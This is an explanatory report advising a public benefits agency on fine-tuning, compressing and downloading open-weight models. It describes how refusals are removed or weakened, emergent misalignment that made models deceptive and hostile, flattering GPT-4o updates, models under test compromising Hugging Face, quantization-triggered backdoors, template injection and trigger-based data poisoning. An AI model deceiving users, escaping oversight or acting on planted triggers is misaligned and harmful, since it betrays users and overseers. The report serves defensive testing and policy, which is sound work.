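The experiments above used training that researchers designed. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had trained and published on Hugging Face. They started with 2,688 derivatives of four small, widely adapted base models and narrowed these to 1,298 with a keyword search of the model descriptions. They then used a language model to check whether each description explained the task, the training method, the data and any safety measures. They hand-picked a varied group from the better-documented models and kept eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B for the main study.

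They compared each derivative with the developer's own instruction-trained version on 15 public tests. Three language models voted on each answer. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| | Llama, developer's version | Llama, average of 8 | Qwen, developer's version | Qwen, average of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
| Resisting requests for cyberattacks | 61.0 | 56.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 |
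| Accepting harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 46.4 | 26.3 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 |
| Average of the four | 40.2 | 36.1 | 51.0 | 43.3 |

The Llama derivatives lost about five points on each kind of safety. The Qwen derivatives barely changed on harmful requests but refused far more harmless ones. Both families lost more than nine points of general ability.

These averages don't show what a typical fine-tune does. The panel includes a Llama model whose maker deliberately removed its refusals and a Qwen model trained on harmful data. The eight derivatives also include Meta's Llama-3.2-1B before instruction training, which accounts for much of the Llama loss. It scored 17.5 points below Meta's finished version on harmful requests and 34.5 points below it on cyberattacks.

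Two more of the eight, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, may have the same problem. On Han and Takahashi's measure of how far the weights have moved, both are 18.3% away from the finished version, the same distance as the raw model. This suggests that their makers started from the raw model and had no finished safeguards to lose. Without these two, the earlier model with this problem, and the model with its refusals removed, the other four lost an average of only 0.6 points on harmful requests. They still lost 9.0 points of general ability.

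Serious accidental losses do seem to happen, though. Sushi-Coder, a Qwen derivative trained on programming problems, fell 13.5 points on harmful requests and 15.8 on cyberattacks. Changes of a point or two mean little, because the three judges all agreed on only 22.4% of the answers they scored. The small models are also a poor guide to the agency's 30-billion-parameter model. Four derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that Han and Takahashi tested lost 2.3 points on harmful requests and 8.5 on general ability, but the makers of at least two had set out to weaken refusals.

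### Why refusals might weaken

One explanation concerns the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt. Researchers can average these numbers over many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

refusal direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that erasing one direction in a model's activations stopped most refusals, while adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Fine-tuning might therefore weaken safeguards by rotating this direction or shrinking the activations along it.

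Han and Takahashi found only weak evidence that models do worse when their refusal direction turns further. Across 12 small derivatives, the rank correlation between turning and overall score was −0.23. Sushi-Coder had one of the largest losses even though its direction had hardly moved (a similarity of 0.97 out of 1). The overall score includes general knowledge, so it doesn't measure refusal alone. Other work has found that refusal involves more than one direction.

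Qi and several co-authors offered another explanation in a 2025 paper, arguing that safety training mostly changes the first words of a model's replies. Once a reply begins "I can't", a refusal usually follows, even if the model has had no safety training and someone else supplied those words. They also found that fine-tuning shifts the probabilities of the opening words most. This could affect the agency because every training letter opens with a greeting. The adapted model may learn to start any reply that way, even when asked for a threatening letter, and a refusal is unlikely to follow "Dear Mr Jones".

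Fine-tuning seems to weaken refusals more by overwriting them than by making the model forget them. Forgetting would be the simplest explanation, since a model trained only on letters sees no examples of refusals as its weights drift. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a related idea called elasticity, in which a model slips back towards its original pretraining, which used far more data than its safety training did. If forgetting were the only cause, mixing refusals into the training data should fix the problem, but it fixes only part of it. Wang and colleagues also found that ordinary examples did little damage, while examples that contradicted the model's refusals did much more.

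### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse in ways unrelated to refusing requests. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security holes and no warning about them. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to get money quickly and arguing for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this spread from a narrow task to unrelated behaviour "emergent misalignment".

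*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that in their controls, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. So the faulty code can't be the whole cause. The model may plausibly be learning to act like an assistant that would give users unsafe code without telling them.

The effect is less common than the first reports suggested. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected as interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters, using 240 test prompts. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code to isolate the effect of the security flaws. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned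 in both training runs, while three other models did so in one.

Training a model on bad advice affects its other behaviour more readily than training it on bad code. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them did worse on the same prompts. Some of those prompts concern safety and harm, so part of the decline is the behaviour the models were trained to show. But seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test.

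Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

Averaged over the 13 flawed sets, the overall shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B. The two newest models had the smallest shifts, 0.079 for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's result may be partly due to its unusual design, because in most of its layers the adapter didn't modify the parts that combine information across tokens.

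Gemma 4 31B, which is on the agency's shortlist, has a low average but a deception shift of 0.425. A shift of that size would take a model that answered deceptively half the time before training to 71%. The usual eight questions can miss such changes entirely. Training on a set of flawed mathematics answers produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but it did produce a deception shift of 0.31.

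Researchers don't yet agree on what makes a model susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. Both could be right, since Schreiber and Goldstein's result depends on models above 200 billion parameters and Domingues and colleagues tested none above 70 billion. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict a model's later alignment scores from its internal activity before the narrow training, which suggests that much depends on the starting model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of that recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled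 for answer length.

A few wrong dates among the agency's 600 letters probably wouldn't cause any of this, because the experiments used training sets built around bad answers. A consistent fault is more worrying, because a model trained on letters that routinely left out appeal rights would be learning to withhold something the reader needs.

### What compression does

Quantization, which the agency might use to fit its model onto a smaller card, can change what the model refuses, even without further training. The evidence is mixed and mostly concerns older models. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Junyuan Hong and colleagues found that models reduced to 4 bits largely kept their scores on safety, fairness and privacy, while reducing them to 3 bits seriously damaged those scores. Pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, also did much more harm than 4-bit quantization.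 But in *Q-resafe* (2025), Kejia Chen and colleagues tested several common quantization methods and found safety losses large enough that they designed a method to repair them.

Meta reported small average losses for its compressed Muse Glimmer, but the model's refusals could have changed more than those averages suggest. The agency's tests of the compressed file should therefore cover refusals as well as letters.

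### Remedies and their costs

**Mixing in safety examples** is easy and helps somewhat. Qi and colleagues added harmful requests with suitable refusals to the Alpaca dataset before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on it. The share of answers with the worst rating fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 such examples and to 19.7% with 500, but was 22.1% with 1,000. The best result undid a little under half of the damage. Qi and colleagues didn't measure whether the model became less useful, and too many refusals could make it turn down legitimate work.

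Limiting how far the weights move somewhat reduces task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one without emergent misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs on insecure code, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. For GPT-4o, they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Stopping early didn't work for models trained on medical advice, which became misaligned well before they had learned the task. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found none that clearly improved alignment at the same training loss.

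Other methods restrict which changes an adapter can make, or penalise changes to the first words of a reply. Domingues and colleagues report that restricting the adapter reduces emergent misalignment but does not remove it. Qi and colleagues reported in 2025 that protecting the first words preserved most refusals with little loss of task performance.

**Patches after training** suit an institution that has downloaded someone else's fine-tune and can't repeat the training. Han and Takahashi compared three patches on their eight Llama derivatives. SafetyLock adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs. RESTA calculates a correction from a safe model and a deliberately unsafe copy of it, then adds that correction to the weights. Their own method, SDA, extracts a refusal direction from the developer's version and packages it as a small adapter. The table shows the average change in points.

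| Patch | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting requests for cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SDA | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

RESTA looks like the safest choice here for an office that must avoid needless refusals. SDA has the highest safety score, but Han and Takahashi built and scored it with prompts from the same 15 tests, though they used different prompts for each. SDA also lowered the overall score of three of the eight models. On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen derivatives, it raised the score for handling harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered the score for accepting harmless ones by 7.6.

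**Outside filters** are separate software, so fine-tuning the main model doesn't weaken them. The agency has no reason to switch them off, so the ease of doing so, which Casper and colleagues stress, matters little here. Their quality varies widely. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran 100 plainly harmful answers through three moderation tools, which flagged 21, 17 and 27 of them. GPT-4, given a detailed rubric, flagged all 100. A good filter therefore needs a capable model of its own, which takes memory and adds a delay. Even a good filter would let through a polite letter that wrongly discourages an appeal, because nothing in the wording looks dangerous.

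### What the benefits agency should test

The agency's 200 test cases check amounts, deadlines and legal wording. All are legitimate requests with correct facts, so a model could pass every one and still have lost its safeguards. Such a loss can barely change how often a model refuses ordinary instructions. One of Wang and colleagues' weakened models refused 3.5% of them, compared with 3.0% before training.

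The 200 cases would miss at least five kinds of failure:

- The model helps with fraud, for example by inventing a landlord's statement to support a claim.
- It obeys an instruction hidden in a claimant's document more readily than before.
- It accepts a caseworker's mistaken claim about the rules and writes a confident letter based on it.
- It writes a colder or less helpful letter when only the claimant's name changes.
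- It refuses to write about a legitimate but sensitive matter, such as drug treatment.

Before training, staff should run all the training prompts through the base model and read any that it refuses. If there are many, training will push the model to answer prompts it now refuses, and it may be better to reword them or leave those cases out. Staff should also check the letters for individual mistakes and for faults that recur across them.

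They can then write roughly 300 harmful or misleading requests and 300 sensitive but legitimate ones, and record the base model's answers with the standing instructions it will have in use. At 500 tokens an answer and 50 tokens a second, generating the 600 answers takes less than two hours. Reading them at a minute each takes ten hours. The agency could have another model sort the answers first, but Han and Takahashi's judges disagreed with one another, which is a good reason for people to read the doubtful ones.

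The software should save several copies of the adapter during training so that staff can go back to an earlier one. After training, staff repeat the 600 requests on the compressed model on the real server, once with any outside filter on and once with it off. If they tested only with the filter on, they could miss that the model had weakened because the filter happened to catch these particular requests.

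The useful comparison is between the two models' answers to the same request. Let b be the number of requests that only the adapted model gets wrong, and c the number that only the base model gets wrong. A simple test for a real change is:

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

If b is 12 and c is 3, z is 2.3, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Staff should calculate z separately for each kind of failure, because a fall in needless refusals could otherwise cancel out a rise in help with fraud. They should also read the worst answers whatever the total is, since one forged statement may matter more than ten clumsy refusals.

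If the adapted model fails the test, the agency can try an earlier copy or a lower learning rate, then add some refusals to the training set and retest. It can also drop the adapter and use standing instructions and sample letters instead, which leaves the developer's safeguards intact.

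## Can deliberate removal of safeguards be prevented, and how much harm does it add?

Nobody has found a way to stop a determined person who has a model's weights from training away its safeguards. Developers can slow this down, and they can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The harm a tampered model adds depends largely on what people could download before its release.

### Why a developer can't take a release back

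A model's refusals come from the same weights as its other behaviour, so anyone who can train the weights can change them. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals by accident, but someone who sets out to remove them can be far more thorough. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) deliberately removed refusals from the company's gpt-oss-120b. The model then refused almost no harmful requests and kept its general ability. Filters that run outside the model are even easier to remove than refusals.

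Most people who want a tampered model can download one instead of making it. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

A company that hosts its own model can correct a mistake. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do that with gpt-oss, because the copies are on other people's machines.

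### Training a model to resist tampering

One defence is to simulate the attack during safety training. Software tampers with a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that it would still refuse harmful requests after the same tampering. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported that safeguards trained this way withstood hundreds of steps of further training, where each step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Their tests used up to 26 simulated attacks. They found little loss of general ability, but Casper and colleagues report that methods able to withstand more training tend to reduce a model's knowledge and fluency.

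A newer method, PATCHER, rehearses longer attacks at a lower cost. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), its developers explain that the software first tampers with a copy for a few hundred steps and records how far each weight moved. It then trains the original to answer safely both with and without that shift:

training loss = ½ × loss(weights + shift) + ½ × loss(weights)

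The loss is low when the model responds safely to harmful requests. Calculating the shift takes a lot of computation, so the software reuses each shift for up to 1,000 steps.

The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the developers also tried models with 4 and 8 billion. They tampered with each protected model for 2,000 steps, using three collections of harmful examples. The table shows how often the smallest model then gave fully harmful answers to a standard set of requests.

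| Examples used for tampering | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| From the same source as the rehearsals | 56% | 18% |
| A second collection | 70% | 37% |
| A third collection | 76% | 71% |

The third row matters most because a real attacker can choose examples that the developer didn't use in training. Protection also weakened as the attacker's collection of examples grew. The model lost little useful ability, at least on school mathematics, the only skill in the main comparison. Training took 1.55 to 2.25 times as long as usual.

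Later work has defeated published methods of this kind. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested 21 open-weight models, including some with published defences, and none kept its safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that such methods can at best make harmful fine-tuning more burdensome.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, where further training can bring it out. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find it and train the model on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without texts on the biology most relevant to weapons.

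The filter first searched every document for a list of technical terms, which cleared more than 90% of the collection. In the full version, a small trained model then classified each flagged document as one to keep or remove. The strictest version skipped this check and removed everything flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. It took a day and a half on 80 accelerators, which would cost about $8,600 at $3 per accelerator-hour.

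O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of scientific text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as more than ten times the resistance of methods applied after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects in the filtered models. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the defences they had added after pretraining. These results make filtering attractive for a model that states and universities are expected to retrain.

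Still, 10,000 steps is a modest obstacle. Each of the researchers' attacks took about 17 hours on two accelerators, or roughly $100 of computing. They argue that an attacker would have more trouble getting good training data, because the research collection they used cost more than $200,000 to build along with its tests. That collection was a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how much protection the difficulty of getting data provides. Their models were small and had no training as assistants, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

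The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. A defence added after pretraining reduced this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the information.

OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. It filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a comparable OpenAI model trained without the halving. Half of a large dataset may be enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues say that the details of the method probably matter, but that developers publish too little about their filters for a proper comparison.

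Filtering works best for specialised facts that appear in few documents. It seems much less useful against toxic language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests. It could not stop the benefits agency's model from inventing a landlord's statement, because that takes only the ability to write an ordinary letter. Filtering out hacking knowledge is also difficult, because people who defend computers need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

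Only the organisation that pretrains a model can use this defence. The benefits agency can't apply it to Gemma, but a public body could use it if it trained its own base model, as the Swiss universities did with Apertus.

### Testing for the worst case before release

Testing only the released version of a model can be badly misleading. On one set of long biology questions, gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it beat the human expert baseline on the same questions.

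OpenAI ran this experiment before releasing the weights to estimate the most harm others could do with them. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical experts, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They made one version that no longer refused, then trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

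They compared the results with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models at the time, and in biology also with open models from three Chinese companies. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
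| Biology, four internal tests | One point better on one, worse on the rest | Usually the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Cybersecurity | Equal or worse | Not tested |

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the tampered versions fell short of "High", and the company released the weights in August 2025.

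Wallace and colleagues list several ways they could have underestimated an attacker. Their training sets were small and their tools simple, and someone else might add back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level hacking exercises. That many attempts might expose an attacker on a live system, but not on a private copy of the same software. Attack methods will also improve after the test, while the weights remain available.

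The comparisons are biased in both directions. The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. For biology, they used a version of o3 with its refusals removed to represent what a skilled attacker might get from the hosted model. Few attackers could get that much, and OpenAI can close their accounts, so this comparison makes the release look safer. The Singapore Consensus treats rigorous worst-case estimation as an unsolved problem.

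Few developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded models from 2025 and found such a test only for gpt-oss. The clearest successor comes from Thinking Machines Lab, which released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios reports that the company put the full weights online but held back those of a smaller version until it had finished testing (*Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026).

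Thinking Machines reports in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested their chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking abilities. These versions did about as well as existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release and found no meaningful increase in real-world risk.

This test was narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing refusals but not training the models to become better at biology or hacking, so its results show what Inkling could already do, not what a well-funded attacker could train it to do. Its account also gives no scores. Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

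### How much does one release add?

Thinking Machines released Inkling because it judged that the model would add little to the risk from open models already in circulation. Researchers call this added harm marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The argument is strong for any single release. If a state published a model that was no better at biology than Gemma 4, an attacker would gain almost nothing, because Gemma 4 is already free. The argument is weaker for a series of releases. Suppose each new open model scores 3 points higher than the previous best on a test of dangerous knowledge. Every developer can truthfully call its own addition small, but after ten releases the best free model scores 30 points higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this build-up, as do Wallace and colleagues, who want developers to consider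 absolute risk as well.

The evidence on actual harm is uneven. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For biological weapons, the studies above measure knowledge and skill in tests, and inferring the likelihood of a real attack from those scores is largely guesswork. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. They think releasing some models might enable serious misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might concentrate a great deal of power.

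In a November 2026 framework written for the social enterprise Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues argue that open models need stricter triggers than hosted ones. A hosted service can reduce the risk by monitoring its users, blocking some requests and closing accounts. An open release has none of these controls, so a level of ability that is acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous to publish. They also argue that developers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced team could get it to do after fine-tuning.

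The framework sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even after others have modified the model, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as a staged release or access for approved users.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a limit for a severe danger, such as biological threats, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

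The right zone also depends on how well society can cope. The same model might be acceptable in a country whose hospitals patch their computers quickly and whose DNA suppliers screen orders, and unacceptable elsewhere. This is sensible in principle, but weights cross borders, so a developer would have to consider the least prepared country as well as its own.

Stricter triggers follow from the loss of control, and the framework applies them only to models near the frontier, with lighter checks for weaker ones. But Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the triggers should be. They recommend an overall judgment, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Z.AI also has a commercial interest in where the zone boundaries are set, because it releases open models.

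### The case for releasing weights

Open weights have helped research. The findings about refusal directions and the opening words of replies, for example, depended on access to the weights and exposed weaknesses that developers can now work on. Open weights also let outsiders check a company's claims about its model, which is harder through an API that the company controls.

In security, defenders can run an open model on their own machines and adapt it to their own software. Thinking Machines points out that the winning team in the US Defense Department's AI Cyber Challenge fine-tuned a model to find and fix vulnerabilities. Attackers can also fine-tune open models. Tse and colleagues accept that openness reduces risk only if defences improve faster than attackers' abilities, and nobody has shown that they do. Finding a flaw quickly is of little benefit to a hospital that takes six months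 to install the patch.

Wider access matters most to states and universities that want to run and adapt models themselves, but most of their work doesn't need a model near the frontier. A ban on publishing the most dangerous models would have very little effect on the benefits agency. It would be a bigger problem for researchers who study how the strongest models fail, because a weaker model may not have the same faults.

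### What a government could release

If a national government trains a model and publishes the weights so that states and universities can adapt it, everyone else in the world can get them too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing how open each release is on how safe the model has proved to be. The government has three main alternatives to releasing everything at once.

| Option | Who holds the weights | What it preserves | What it gives up |
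|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone | Free adaptation, local use and public scrutiny | Any control over misuse |
| Gated download | Approved institutions | Local use and most adaptation | Public scrutiny and access for everyone else; one leak ends the control |
| Staged release | The government at first, possibly everyone later | A chance to find problems before publication | Time; the last stage carries the risks of a full release |
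| Hosted fine-tuning | The government or its contractor | Adaptation, monitoring and the power to withdraw access | Local and offline use, and an independent copy |

**Gated download** suits institutions that must keep their records in-house. In CFG's *can open weight models ever be safe*, the European think tank suggests that some future weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. The difficulty is that every approved copy can leak, as Mistral's model did through an early customer's employee. If n institutions each have a chance p of leaking the file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is:

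1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 institutions each have an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Gating therefore works better for five national laboratories than for every state agency and university.

**Staged release** lets the government learn from a limited group before it takes an irreversible step, such as releasing weights. In August 2026, Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners for testing, then to a wider group and API users, and released the weights last. Staging is only useful if the government is prepared to stop partway. Thinking Machines recommends it but says it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

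**Hosted fine-tuning** lets customers train a model without receiving its weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, and says the service captures most of the benefits of openness. That is a fair description for a university team trying out training methods, but less so for the benefits agency, which would have to send case files to the host whenever it wanted a letter drafted. The rules on tax and medical data would still apply to those files. Hosted fine-tuning carries more risk than ordinary API access because customers can retrain the model, but the host can watch for misuse and cut them off.

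Encryption might one day let a state run a model without being able to read or alter its weights. According to Casper and colleagues, current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the agency's model.

Full release is probably the right choice for a model that writes benefit letters. Anyone can already download Gemma 4 31B or Muse Glimmer, and a few hundred letters about invented households teach a model nothing about pathogens or hacking. If the government started from one of those models, it could publish just the adapter.

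A model that a university has adapted might need more caution than the model it started from. Wallace and colleagues warn that training a model for ordinary science or cybersecurity can also give it dangerous abilities. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on unpublished virology protocols should therefore test that version for misuse before publishing it, even if the base model passed every test.

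If the government's model were clearly better at biology or hacking than anything people could already download, the government should begin by offering hosted fine-tuning to most users and supervised access to the weights to a few safety researchers. It could publish the weights later, after worst-case tests or once other open models had caught up. Until then, agencies that can't send their records to a host could use a weaker open model.

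## Can a public body trust a model it downloads?

The benefits agency can check that its copy of a model is identical to the one the developer published, and it can test how that copy behaves. It can't prove that the model has no backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers have planted backdoors in models of many sizes, and no test finds every backdoor. The agency's best protection is to take as few files as possible from sources it doesn't know.

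Suppose the agency instead considers using a model that others have already adapted. A contractor in another state has fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B to write benefit letters and published the result, and a hobbyist has compressed that version to 4 bits so that it fits on one cheap graphics card. The agency could download the hobbyist's file in an afternoon and skip seven weeks of writing training letters, but it would then be relying on Google, the site that stores the files, the contractor and the hobbyist.

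### What can go wrong on a public hub

Most open models reach users through Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can upload one. Some older model files use pickle, the format behind the vLLM flaw, so opening such a file can run any code its maker put inside. In February 2024 the security firm JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face containing malicious code, including one that gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code, but a year later another firm, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that the scanner had missed. Their makers had deliberately broken the files partway through, and the code ran before the loading software reached the broken part.

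A newer format, safetensors, stores only numbers and their labels, so opening the file does not run any code. The agency should require this format and refuse any model that requires the server to run extra program files from the model's download page, because those files bring back the risk that safetensors removes.

By April 2025, the firm Protect AI had found more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 Hugging Face models. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, uses this count to argue that backdoors in weights already occur in open models. The count is better evidence of unsafe files, because scanners of this kind mainly look for dangerous code and can't predict how a model with billions of weights will behave.

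A file that is safe to open can still be the wrong model. In 2023 the French firm Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The firm uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real developer's name, EleutherAI. The edited model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1%. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks showed that strangers could register the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts and publish new models at the old addresses. Software that fetches a model by name would download the stranger's version, so the agency should record the exact version it approved as well as the name.

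The hub itself can also be compromised, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. An intruder who can change a model file on a hub may also be able to change the fingerprint displayed beside it, so that the two still match. The agency should therefore get the fingerprint from somewhere else, such as the developer's website.

### A stranger's fine-tune and a compressed copy

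The contractor's model comes with a description page that the contractor wrote and nobody checked. Han and Takahashi note that organisations increasingly use public derivatives but lack the original training recipe and the budget to redo the safety training. The contractor may have accidentally weakened the model's safeguards, copied letters with outdated rules, or used examples from a poisoned source.

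A vendor may not even name the base model it built on. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a case from a congressional investigation. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Customers learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Nobody has suggested that Composer 2 was sabotaged, but a customer with a policy against Chinese models could have broken that policy without knowing.

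Compressing a model gives an attacker another opportunity, because it rounds the weights and hides differences between them. If the available values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich used this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They first trained a model to misbehave and worked out the range within which each weight would round to the same value. Then they trained the full-size model to behave well again while keeping every weight inside its range. The full-size model would behave well when tested, but compressing it would restore the bad behaviour.

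In 2025 the same group extended the attack to GGUF, a format that many hobbyists use for compressed models. In one test, compression raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. The security firm Pillar Security pointed out that a GGUF file also contains a template, a small program that arranges the user's words before the model reads them. An attacker could use the template to insert extra instructions, which could make the letters wrong even if the weights were sound.

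The agency can avoid the risk that comes from the hobbyist by doing its own compression, which takes little time. It would still have to test the compressed file, because the trap could be in the contractor's weights.

### How much poisoned data is enough?

An attacker can plant a backdoor without breaking into a developer's computers, because developers train on data from the open web. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that buying expired web addresses for $60 would have let them control 0.01% of the images in a widely used training dataset.

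An attacker may need to poison far less than 0.01% of a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents in which a short trigger phrase came before gibberish. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, but 100 did not work reliably. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

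These experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. People had often assumed that an attacker would have to poison a fixed share, which would make large models harder to attack. However, the experiments tested a simple, harmless behaviour, and it isn't clear that 250 documents would be enough to teach a larger model something subtler, such as leaving appeal rights out of letters to one town.

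### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that some poisoned data has almost no effect until someone mixes it with clean data. They told a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained only numbers. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on these examples, it never answered in German. They then mixed the same examples with 100,000 ordinary number lists for users with other names. A model trained on this mixture gave German answers to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

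Longer training doesn't explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression:

trait = a × task + b × trigger

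The model's tendency to answer in German can be written as a × task + b × trigger, where the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) each count as 1 when present and 0 when absent. Both are present in every poisoned example, so any a and b that add up to 1 will fit, and training tends to give most of the weight to the task. An ordinary question from Michael contains only the trigger, so with b close to 0 the model doesn't answer it in German. The clean lists contain the task without the trigger and no German, which forces a down to 0 and therefore b up to 1.

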